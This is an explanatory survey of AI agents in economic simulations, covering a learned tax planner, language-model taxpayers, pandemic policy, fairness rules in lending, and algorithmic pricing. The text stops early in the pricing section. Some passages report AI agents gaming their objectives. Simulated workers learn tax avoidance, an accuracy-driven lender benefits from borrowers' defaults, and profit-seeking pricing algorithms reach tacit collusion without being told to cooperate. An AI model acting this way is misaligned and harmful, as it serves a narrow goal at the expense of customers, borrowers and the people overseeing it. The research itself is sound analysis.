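In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with real people, AI seemed to help both adopters and non-adopters, rather than enriching adopters at others' expense. People negotiated in groups and could hand their decisions to an AI. Adopters seemed to gain slightly, but non-adopters in the same games earned even more, 0.218 on average against 0.201. If people copied the highest earners, as they do in the 2019 model, they would tend to give up an AI that was helping both groups.

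## The AI Economist: tax policy under different welfare objectives

In the models of Fernandes and colleagues, each AI serves one person. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the software company Salesforce, simulates a small economy in which AI workers earn money and an AI planner acts as the government, setting their income tax.

The planner's objective is a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's circumstances into a single score. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, revised 2021) trained planners with two such formulas.

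### A small economy of builders and traders

Four workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone, which reappear at random after someone takes them. Workers can sell these materials to each other or use one unit of each to build a house, for which they receive coins from the wider economy. More skilled builders receive more, and in the 2020 version the four workers earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house. Nobody had programmed the workers to specialize, but with training the two least skilled stopped building and earned their coins by selling wood and stone, mostly to the most skilled worker.

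Each simulation lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The planner sets the tax rates at the start of each year, collects the tax at the end and shares it equally among the workers. It sees their incomes and trades, but not their skills.

The seven tax brackets come from the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate applies only to income within its bracket. Under the US rates, a worker who earns 100 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the next 29.8, 22% on the next 44.7 and 24% on the last 15.8, for a total of about 18 coins. In the 2021 version, the planner can set each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules.

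Each worker learns to maximise its utility:

*u* = (*C*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *L*

*C* is the worker's coins and *L* is its total labour so far. In 2021, a move took 0.21 units of labour and building a house took 2.1. The parameter *η*, set to 0.23, makes an extra coin worth less to a richer worker. An extra coin adds about 0.59 to utility for a worker with 10 coins and about 0.20 for a worker with 1,000.

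Suppose a builder with 1,000 coins already has the materials for a house that would bring in 22 more. Those 22 coins are worth about 4.5 units of utility, so building the house is worth the 2.1 units of labour it takes. With a 60% tax, the builder keeps 8.8 coins, worth 1.8 units, and is better off not building. The model therefore needs no separate assumption about how strongly taxes discourage work.

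### Two definitions of social welfare

The first objective multiplies equality by productivity:

equality = 1 − Gini × *N* / (*N* − 1)

productivity = total coins held by all workers

*N* is the number of workers. The factor *N*/(*N* − 1) ensures that equality is 0 when one worker has everything.

This product has a property that is easy to miss. With four workers whose coins are *x*₁ to *x*₄, from poorest to richest, the formulas simplify to

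equality × productivity = 2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃ + 0*x*₄

An extra coin for the richest worker raises productivity and lowers equality by amounts that exactly cancel in the planner's score. The coin therefore raises the score only if it reaches someone else, through taxes or trade.

The second objective is a weighted total of the workers' utilities:

welfare = sum over workers of *ω* × *u*

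Each worker's weight *ω* is proportional to 1/*C*, so poorer workers count for more, and the weights add up to 1. Unlike the first objective, this one takes labour into account.

An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Without tax, two workers would earn 20 and 60 coins. For simplicity, each worker's utility is their coins minus the effort of earning them. Earning *z* coins takes *z*²/(2*s*) of effort, where *s* is 20 for the first worker and 60 for the second. Each worker treats the shared tax revenue as fixed and works until earning more would no longer raise their utility, so a flat tax of 20% makes both earn 20% less.

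| | No tax | 20% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Income before tax | 20 and 60 | 16 and 48 |
| Coins after tax and redistribution | 20 and 60 | 19.2 and 44.8 |
| Cost of effort | 10 and 30 | 6.4 and 19.2 |
| Utility | 10 and 30 | 12.8 and 25.6 |
| Equality | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Productivity | 80 | 64 |
| Equality × productivity | 40 | 38.4 |
| Weighted utility | 15 | 16.6 |

A planner with the first objective chooses no tax, and a planner with the second chooses the 20% tax. Under the tax, the poorer worker ends up with slightly fewer coins but works much less, and only the second objective counts the saved effort. If the planners could choose any flat rate, the first would still choose zero and the second would choose about 22.5%.

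### Training the workers and the planner together

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the reward formula stays fixed, but here every change in the tax rates changes which actions benefit the workers. The planner has a similar problem because its score depends on workers who are still learning. The goal of this two-level learning is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader makes the best choice given that the followers will respond in their own interest. The same structure arises whenever someone sets rules for people who adapt to them. For example, *Deep mechanism design* discusses a planner that uses incentives or penalties to stop people exhausting a shared resource such as a fishery.

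Training can easily collapse. Untrained workers wander about and earn little, while their labour lowers their reward. If an untrained planner also taxes away most of that income, the workers may learn to do nothing, and the planner then learns from an economy in which nobody works.

Zheng and colleagues used a curriculum, starting with easy problems and making them harder. The workers first learn without taxes, while the utility they lose by working gradually rises. Taxes are then introduced with a maximum rate of 10%, and this cap rises to 100% over 27 million steps. During this period, the training also pushes the planner to set highly random rates, so that the workers learn to respond to many different tax schedules. That pressure fades over 50 million steps, out of a billion in total.

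The journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), reports that the planner failed to improve if the randomness faded too quickly. Even with the curriculum, the planner's score varied widely early in training before it stabilized.

The researchers checked the method on a simpler economy where the best tax schedule is already known from economic theory. A hundred workers each decided once how much to work, and they did not affect one another. The planner learned nearly the same schedule as the theoretical one.

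### The Saez formula

That theoretical schedule comes from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The best marginal tax rate at income *z* is

*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) × *e*(*z*))

*G* is the average weight that the welfare function gives to people who earn more than *z*, where 1 is the population average. The quantity *a* compares the income of people at *z* with the number of people above them, so it is high when raising the rate at *z* would discourage many people there but collect more tax from few people above. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%.

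If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the formula gives a rate of 26% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% with an elasticity of 3. Both elasticities come from Zheng and colleagues' four-worker economy. They estimated 0.87 from simulated incomes and tax rates using a standard statistical method, but the formula produced the most welfare when they assumed an elasticity of about 3.

The paper attributes much of this gap to trade. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder pays it. But the builder then buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers lose income. The Saez formula assumes that people's responses don't affect each other, so it doesn't account for this loss.

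### What the planner achieved

The 2020 paper compared the planner, whose objective was equality × productivity, with no taxes, the US federal rates and the Saez formula. Workers trained separately under each policy. Compared with the free market, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product of the two was about 31% higher. It was also 16% higher than under the Saez formula, which came second.

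That comparison put the Saez formula at a disadvantage because the researchers used a statistical estimate of the elasticity. In 2021 they instead searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best. The table shows the planner's remaining advantage over Saez on an open map, where workers can reach every area.

| Workers | Weighted utility | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
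| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

Weighted utility is the fairer comparison because the Saez formula is meant to maximise a weighted total of utilities, and on that measure the planner's advantage with ten workers is small. The researchers also tried four maps that water divides into a rich half and a poor half, each with a different group of workers in the rich half. The planner had the highest average score on every map, but on one of them its lead over the US rates in equality × productivity was not statistically significant.

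With four workers on the open map, the planner taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and the brackets on either side most lightly. The least skilled workers earned 9% more from trade than under the other tax systems, and the most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the rest.

With four workers, changing the objective made little difference to the tax schedule. With ten, the schedules differed, and overall rates were lower for equality × productivity, as in the invented example. A developer who tested only the smaller economy might have concluded that the objective hardly mattered. Moving the same ten workers around a divided map also changed the schedule, and Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for the rates the planner chose.

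### Workers learned to avoid tax

High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income. This lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 160 coins and 10% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 160 coins in tax. Earning all 320 in one year and nothing in the other reduces the tax to 96.

The workers did this under the Saez taxes and the planner's taxes, but not under the US rates, which rise with income. This avoidance is legal because the simulation gives workers no way to hide income. Zheng and colleagues found that the planner lost more revenue as avoidance increased, but still collected the most.

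### The test with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested one learned tax schedule on people. They recruited US participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each group was meant to play under all four tax systems in random order, and players earned a bonus proportional to their utility.

The researchers had to simplify the game for human players. They removed trading because players found it too hard to use, made building the only action with a labour cost, and divided the tax bracket limits by three because people produced less than the AI workers. They used a fixed tax schedule, nicknamed "Camelback", instead of letting the planner adjust its rates during the game.

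In the first batch of games, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US taxes on equality × productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. This matched the simulation, where it had also performed about as well as Saez. In a second batch, Camelback beat all three alternatives on weighted utility.

This is evidence that a tax schedule learned on AI workers can work for people, at least in a five-minute game. But people often blocked each other's access to materials, which the AI workers did not do. The analysis also left out 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins. Many of these games probably had players with connection problems, but the filter could also have removed games in which taxes discouraged people from working.

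### A version fitted to pandemic data

The tax simulations used no real data on how people behave. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the same two-level method to COVID-19 with a model that they fitted to US data. The 50 states and Washington, D.C. each choose how strictly to close businesses and public life, on a scale with ten levels. The federal government chooses a daily payment of up to $55 per person. Each government maximises

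*F* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*E*

*H* is a health score that falls with deaths, *E* is an economic score that rises with output, and *α* is the priority given to health. Federal payments offset some of a state's economic losses from closures, so they encourage stricter measures.

In the model, stricter closures reduce infections after a 29-day delay but raise unemployment. The researchers fitted these effects to data from 2020, then simulated January to April 2021 using states' actual closures and compared the results with what happened. The simulation explained 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. This is a proper validation test, though the fit for deaths is modest. The test also can't show what would have happened under the AI's closures, because no state tried them.

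The AI governments imposed stricter closures at first and reopened sooner. In the simulation, this led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment than the real measures, and raised federal welfare by 4.7%. Welfare also rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. This advantage remained under most changes to the assumed effects of closures on infections and jobs.

The recommended spending was far more sensitive to the goal. With each *α* set to the value at which the real measures scored best, the AI federal government spent $35 billion on payments, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the researchers quadrupled the weight of health relative to the economy in the federal government's goal, it spent $4.4 trillion. Which amount is right depends on how much a government should pay to prevent a death, and better data on the virus would not settle that.

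The simulation also benefits from hindsight, because the AI's measures begin in March 2020 but the model behind them uses data from the whole year. In the simulation, infections never cross state lines, and a closure affects everyone in a state equally. Trott and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its AI policies for real policymaking.

### Objections and replies

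One objection from economics is that people don't calculate their best response to a tax as these simulated workers do. Zheng and colleagues reply that rational behaviour is a useful benchmark, and a reasonable assumption for taxes because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. This is plausible for a business owner with an accountant, but less so for people who don't know their marginal rate. The players who blocked each other also show that people can behave unexpectedly even in a simple game.

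The AI Economist paper also argues that its method avoids the Lucas critique, the objection that past data mislead because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The simulated workers do adapt to each new tax. But the modellers chose what the workers value and what they can do, and set how much working reduces their utility so that the spread of incomes roughly matched that of the United States in 2018. The simulated incomes could match that spread even if the workers responded to a tax rise quite differently from Americans.

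The simulated economy is also tiny and leaves out most of what real taxpayers can do, including hiding income. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say their conclusions are not meant for the real world. They suggest simulating more workers and fitting the model to real data.

A government would also have to explain its taxes to voters. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between a tax schedule's simplicity and the welfare it produces. For the pandemic, Trott and colleagues used a simpler kind of AI policy, in which anyone can see how much each input, such as the number of infections, pushes a state towards stricter closures. They could see, for example, that the AI relaxed closures partly because time had passed, and a public official might want to remove that effect.

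### Language models as taxpayers and planners

Some newer simulations replace the workers with language-model agents, in the hope that they will behave more like people. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each household has a name, age, job and savings, and a language model sets how willing the household is to work each month and how much of its money it spends.

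Another language model, the planner, sets the taxes. Its instructions list everyone's income and wealth and the recent figures for equality and productivity, followed by a request to build the society "that you consider best". The planner therefore relies only on these instructions and its trained dispositions, with no formula to maximise.

Wang and colleagues scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity. The planner did about as well as the US and Saez taxes for the first 40 months and better after that. The long-run advantage largely remained when they used two other language models as the planner. But the general formula they print for the Saez taxes differs from Saez's own and gives higher rates when people respond more strongly to tax, so outperforming the Saez taxes may be weak evidence for the planner.

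A more basic problem is that the free market had the lowest productivity in this simulation but always had the highest in the AI Economist. The two simulations gave opposite results on whether taxing and redistributing income raises or lowers productivity, a question central to any choice of tax rates.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 language-model workers skills that matched US census data, along with short biographies. One worker is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. They argue that agents that reason in words make it easier to see how people's preferences lead to the results. The planner is also a language model, and its objective is the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's income. It adjusts the tax rates after each simulated tax year, using a written record of what has worked so far.

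Two-level learning was again sensitive to timing. When a tax year lasted 8 steps, the workers had too little time to adapt, and the planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare. With 128 steps, it reached 90%.

The planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the US rates. In the main comparison, a tuned "Saez" schedule produced 114% more, although the abstract describes an improvement over Saez. The researchers found the tuned schedule by testing small changes to the planner's, so the planner had missed a better schedule close to its own. The size of both gains also depends on an unusual assumption that a worker can lose half its utility if a language model judges it dissatisfied with the taxes.

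Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The instructions still defined a good society in the same way, but the planner now needed a majority to stay in power.

Neither study compares its agents' behaviour with how real people responded to a tax change. The census data in *LLM Economist* describe what people earn, but not how much less they would work if their taxes rose. Researchers could simulate a past tax reform and compare the results with what taxpayers did. They would have to choose the reform carefully, because a language model's training data may include the outcome.

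## Lending algorithms: profit and fairness rules over time

The loans a lending algorithm approves this year affect who qualifies next year, because repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this feedback to find out whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group help it.

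The model has one lender and two groups, A and B, with A scoring lower on average. The lender sets a cutoff score for each group to make as much profit as its fairness rule allows. Separate cutoffs may face legal challenges, but some fairness rules generally can't be met without them.

### Three lending rules

For each group, let *π*(*x*) be the share of members with score *x*, *τ*(*x*) the fraction of those members the lender approves, and *ρ*(*x*) the probability that they would repay. Two quantities then define the rules:

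approval rate = sum over *x* of *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*)

true positive rate = (sum over *x* of *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*) × *ρ*(*x*)) / (sum over *x* of *π*(*x*) × *ρ*(*x*))

The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. If 100 members of a group would repay and the lender approves 60 of them, the group's rate is 60%.

| Rule | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
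| Profit maximisation | total profit | none |
| Demographic parity | total profit | equal approval rates in A and B |
| Equal opportunity | total profit | equal true positive rates in A and B |

### Two break-even points

Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. The expected change from a loan is therefore

75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150

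A default lowers the borrower's credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment, *ρ*, exceeds two thirds. In one version of the test, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan. If the gain is 1, the expected profit is *ρ* − 4(1 − *ρ*) = 5*ρ* − 4, so the lender needs a repayment chance above 80% to expect a profit. WhyNot's *Delayed Impact*, a later open-source version of the simulator, uses the same score penalty and lender's loss as its standard settings.

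When an applicant's chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, a loan raises the borrower's expected credit score but loses the lender money on average. A fairness rule can help the group by making the lender approve these applicants. Below 67%, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score and still loses the lender money on average.

A lender who only maximises profit lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so it never lowers a group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove this for any profit-maximising lender whose break-even chance of repayment is at least as high as the chance at which a loan leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average. A lender who lost only as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan would break even at 50%, and would make many loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

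### The outcome curve

The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the lender approves more of its members, starting with the highest scores. Rejected applicants' scores stay the same in this model, so the average change across the whole group is

Δ*μ* = sum over *x* of *π*(*x*) × *τ*(*x*) × (225*ρ*(*x*) − 150)

The slope of the curve at any approval rate is the expected score change of the next applicant approved. Each one has a lower score than the last and is less likely to repay, so the slope falls as the approval rate rises. The curve therefore rises, peaks where the next applicant's chance of repayment is two thirds, and then declines.

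The table below describes an invented group A. The last column is the average change across the whole group if the lender approves everyone down to that row.

| Members of A | Chance of repayment | Score change per loan | Profit per loan | Group's average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | +10.5 |
| Next 20% | 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | +12.0 |
| Next 30% | 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
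| Last 30% | 30% | −82.5 | −2.5 | −24.0 |

A profit-maximising lender approves the top 20% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Approval rates between 20% and 44% raise the average by more than that, with the largest gain at 40%. Between 44% and about 71%, the average still rises, but by less than under profit maximisation, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At about 71% the average doesn't change, which they call stagnation, and above that it falls, which they call active harm.

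These are averages. Even at the best approval rate, 30% of the borrowers in the second row default and lose 150 points each.

### Why small groups can get too many loans

Suppose 80% of group B have a 90% chance of repayment and the other 20% have a 50% chance. Without a fairness rule, the lender approves 80% of B and 20% of A. To equalise the approval rates, it can make more loans to A, refuse profitable applicants in B, or do both. If A is small, extra loans to A cost little in total, so the lender makes them, even though some are likely to fail.

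The table shows what the lender does under each fairness rule as A's share of the population varies. Under profit maximisation, A's approval rate is always 20% and A's average change is +10.5.

| A's share of the population | Demographic parity: approvals in A, average change | Equal opportunity: approvals in A, average change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40%, +12.0 | 40%, +12.0 |
| 22% | 70%, +0.75 | 40%, +12.0 |
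| 12% | 80%, −7.5 | 70%, +0.75 |
| 5% | 80%, −7.5 | 77%, −5.2 |

In this example, demographic parity produces the best possible result for group A when A is 30% of the population, but lowers A's scores when A is 12%. Equal opportunity does less damage here, but Liu and colleagues found other cases where it harms a group that demographic parity would help.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 40% of A have a 95% chance of repayment and the rest have a 5% chance, while 60% of B have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. A profit-maximising lender approves 40% of A and 60% of B. This includes 93% of the people in A who would repay, but only 66% of those in B. If A is a minority, the cheapest way to equalise these two percentages is to cut A's approval rate to 28%.

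Fairness rules do better if the lender underestimates group A's scores. The lender then makes too few loans to A, so lending can increase further before it does harm.

Liu and colleagues also propose maximising group A's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the first example, approving the best 40% of A would cost the lender all its profit on that group. If it gave up half of that profit, it could approve 30%, for an average gain of 11.25 points. This method avoids harmful loans only if the lender can predict how loans affect scores.

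### The test on FICO scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The data show how scores were distributed among Black and white people, and how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers weighted the Black group at 18% and the white group at 82%.

When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Neither equal opportunity nor profit maximisation lowered it, and their effects were similar. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered the score. A loan then needs about a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so the lender approves fewer people and can equalise the two groups' approval rates with fewer risky loans.

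The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the researchers chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point loss for default. With the same loss, a loan would need more than an 80% chance of repayment to raise the expected score if repayment added 37.5 points, but only more than a 50% chance if it added 150. Whether demographic parity harms the Black group may therefore depend on these choices. The repayment rates also come from accounts people already had, and taking on another loan could make them more likely to default.

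### A hundred rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues simulated a single round because other economic changes might matter more than lending over longer periods. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google ran a simplified version of the lending problem for 100 steps. Srinivasan describes the results and the software in *ML-fairness-gym* (2020).

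Over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity lender widened the credit gap more than the profit-maximising lender did. It sometimes used a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group, whose members then defaulted more often and lost credit score points. In the single round with FICO scores, the two lending rules had looked about equally good for the Black group.

But the equal-opportunity lender also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Srinivasan notes that one could call either lender better for the group, depending on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or by access to loans. A simulation that records only scores leaves out any benefit borrowers get from using the money.

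The longer simulation also showed that the rule can equalize true positive rates at every step without equalizing them overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of would-be repayers in both groups in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 300 would-be repayers in the first year and 100 in the second, while group B has 100 and then 300. Over the two years, the lender approves 57.5% of A's would-be repayers and 72.5% of B's, even though it passed the fairness test each year.

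Simulating more rounds of lending can reveal effects like these, but it also lets errors accumulate. If the simulation awards 10 points too many for each repayment, a borrower who repays ten loans ends up with a score 100 points too high.

### Which settings matter most

Nobody knows the right settings, so a developer can try many different ones. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that does this and estimates how much each setting contributes to unfairness. It repeats the simulation for each combination of settings until the average result is stable, then fits a regression to the results.

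The lending study varied five things: the lender's rule (profit maximisation or equal opportunity), its loss on a default relative to its gain on a repaid loan, the points that repayment adds to a borrower's score, the points that default subtracts, and how the simulation draws score changes. This gave 768 combinations and 6,844 simulated histories. In about 45% of the combinations, the gap in approval rates between groups grew by more than 5 percentage points on average.

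The choice of rule explained about 77% of the variation in unfairness. The lender's relative loss and its interaction with the rule each explained about 9%. The penalty for default explained just over 1%, and the reward for repayment less than that. The profit-maximising lender was the fairer of the two in the long run.

This result depends heavily on how She and colleagues measured unfairness. They took the largest gap in approval rates during a run and subtracted the gap at the start. A lender whose gap starts at 30 points and peaks at 31 therefore scores better than one whose gap starts at 2 and peaks at 8. A profit-maximising lender could look fair because its gap was already large at the start.

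The measure may also explain why the points for repayment and default seemed to matter so little. Depending on which of the study's values are used, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above a threshold that ranges from 44% to 83%. That variation could greatly affect borrowers' scores, even if it has little effect on the gap in approvals.

Developers can run a sample of the combinations instead of all of them. A sample of 135, chosen so that every set of three values appeared together at least once, took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and produced nearly the same ranking.

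### Repayments the lender never sees

A simulator such as WhyNot's can compute whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a real lender finds out only about the people it approves. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender can therefore appear fair in its own records while treating groups of applicants unequally.

Equal opportunity is the clearest case. If the lender checks only the people it approved, 100% of the repayers in both groups will have received a loan. The lender will therefore always pass the check, however many good borrowers it turned away.

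The lender could use a second model to predict which rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions can hide a gap too. For the difference between the groups' repayment ability, Valdrighi and colleagues derive

measured gap = true gap + (*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀)

where *r* is a group's rejection rate and *e* is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among its rejected applicants. Suppose group 1's true repayment rate is 5 points lower than group 0's. The lender rejects 60% of group 1 and overestimates their repayment by 10 points, which adds 6 points. It rejects 20% of group 0 and overestimates by 5 points, which adds 1. The measured gap is −5 + 6 − 1 = 0.

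Valdrighi and colleagues estimate these errors from applicants whom earlier versions of the policy approved, giving more weight to those who resemble the people the current policy rejects. Their algorithm also encourages the lender to approve a wider range of applicants to learn from them. In partly synthetic environments, it was about as fair and profitable as an algorithm given every applicant's true repayment ability. A real lender would have to weigh what it learns from exploratory loans against the harm to borrowers who default on them.

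### When a fairer rule also helps the lender

In 2018, fairness came at the lender's expense. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether this is still true once borrowers' scores have changed. Their lender minimises

(1 − *λ*) × lender's loss + *λ* × unfairness

where *λ* is the weight on fairness, from 0 to 1.

An applicant with a 79% chance of repaying is just below the 80% break-even point, so the first loan has an expected profit of −0.05. If repaying it raised the applicant's chance of repaying a second loan to 85%, that loan would have an expected profit of 0.25. If the applicant defaulted, the lender would refuse the second loan and lose nothing more. The second round would therefore be worth 0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20 on average, which more than covers the expected loss on the first.

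Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 applicants sampled from the FICO data. They defined unfairness as the rejection rate of the worse-off group. With 75 points for repayment, any fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was better for the lender or for fairness without being worse for the other. At a weight of 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, and the cutoff for white applicants stayed the same. The minimum sensible weight was 0.09 with 37.5 points and 0.27 with 150 points.

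The result changed when unfairness meant the difference between the two groups' rejection rates. The lender could then reduce unfairness by rejecting more white applicants, and it lost more by doing so than it gained from lending to Black applicants. Its second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

The comparison also counts only the second round. Lending to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying loses the lender an average of 0.25 in the first round. If repayment again raises the chance to 85%, the lender gains an average of about 0.19 in the second, which leaves a net loss of about 0.06 over both rounds.

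More fundamentally, the model assumes that a higher score makes a borrower more likely to repay. In the simulation, a borrower who gains 75 points immediately becomes as reliable as people who already had the higher score. In reality, repaying a loan may mostly reveal that the borrower was already reliable. The lender would still learn something useful, but the loan would help the borrower less than it does in the simulation.

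The study also shows how a badly chosen objective can reward harm. In one set of runs, repaying a loan added nothing to an applicant's credit score, and defaulting removed 150 points. A lender whose objective was accuracy appeared to improve when it approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, because their scores then fell and it was more often right to reject them the next time. A lender whose objective was profit showed no such improvement.

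### No comparison with real borrowers' later scores

None of these lending studies compares its simulated score changes with what later happened to real borrowers. She and colleagues say they did not validate their simulations against the real world and knew of no data that would let them. Trying every combination of settings on real applicants would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable.

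They instead compared their findings with Liu and colleagues' theory, which also implies that equal opportunity can increase unfairness over time. But FairSense uses the same credit data and takes much of its lending model from the earlier studies, so this agreement is weak evidence about real borrowers. The gap seems common in the field. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical study as proposing a model of how a population changes, using it to expose unfairness, and suggesting a fairer policy.

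A lender could test the central assumption without trying out a new rule. It could compare past applicants who scored just above its cutoff with those who scored just below, using their credit scores two years later. The two groups would have been nearly alike when they applied, so a later difference would mostly reflect the loan. This would measure the loan's effect on applicants near the cutoff, who are the people a modest change in the lending rule would affect. It would be less informative about demographic parity in the invented example, which extends loans to people far below the old cutoff.

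## Pricing agents told to pursue profit

The profit-maximising lender in Liu and colleagues' model had no competitors. When rival firms each give an AI the goal of profit, the outcome also depends on how the AIs react to one another. If they keep undercutting each other, customers pay a competitive price. If each one learns that undercutting is unprofitable, prices can stay high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

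### A market with two sellers

Most simulations of this problem use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period they set their prices at the same time, then see what the other charged. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), scale the market so that the first firm sells

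*q*₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4*p*₁) / (e^(8 − 4*p*₁) + e^(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither firm. Profit is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

The competitive price is 1.473. If both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price, and each earns 22.29. The monopoly price is 1.925, which a single owner of both firms would choose. Each firm then earns 33.75. The profit index places any outcome between these two:

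index = (average profit per firm − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29)

It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 1 |
| 1.65 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 0.70 |
| 1.65 | 1.65 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 0.58 |
| 2.20 | 2.20 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.53 |

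The last row shows a weakness of the index. Above the monopoly price, firms lose so many customers that their profits fall, so the index falls too, even though customers are paying more. Because the index measures the firms' gains, the price is also needed to judge the effect on customers.

The third row shows why high prices are hard to maintain. A firm that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.65 earns 7.4 more in that period. But suppose both firms then charge the competitive price forever. The firm that made the cut loses about 11.5 in every later period. If it values each period's profit at *δ* times the previous period's, the cut doesn't pay as long as

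*δ* ≥ (41.15 − 33.75) / (41.15 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of this form for a simpler market. Two patient sellers can therefore keep prices high through the threat of a price war, without communicating.

### Simple algorithms that learned high prices

Calvano and colleagues let the firms set prices with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each price it could charge after each pair of prices in the previous period. The entry estimates all the profit that would follow, with later profit counting for less. After each period, the algorithm moves the entry it used part of the way towards

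profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the new situation

Suppose an entry is 500, the algorithm earns 30, and its best estimate for the new situation is 520. With *δ* = 0.95, the target is 524. Moving the entry 15% of the way to the target makes it 503.6. The algorithm tries many prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest entry.

Two pricing algorithms told to pursue profit reached prices well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), each learned to lower its price when the other did, then raise it again slowly. The same paper describes other algorithms that reach high prices with too little memory to threaten a rival with price cuts, so high prices alone don't prove that such a threat exists.

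It was unclear whether algorithms could learn to collude in a real market. They needed about a million periods to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with German petrol stations, which change prices about once an hour. At that rate, a million periods would take 114 years. The paper also finds that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and many other learning algorithms end up near the competitive price.

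### The same goal in different words

Language models already know something about business, so they don't need a million periods to learn to set prices. Fish and colleagues first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, so they used it for the experiment with two sellers.

Each agent received its costs, the last 100 periods of prices, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was an AI. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

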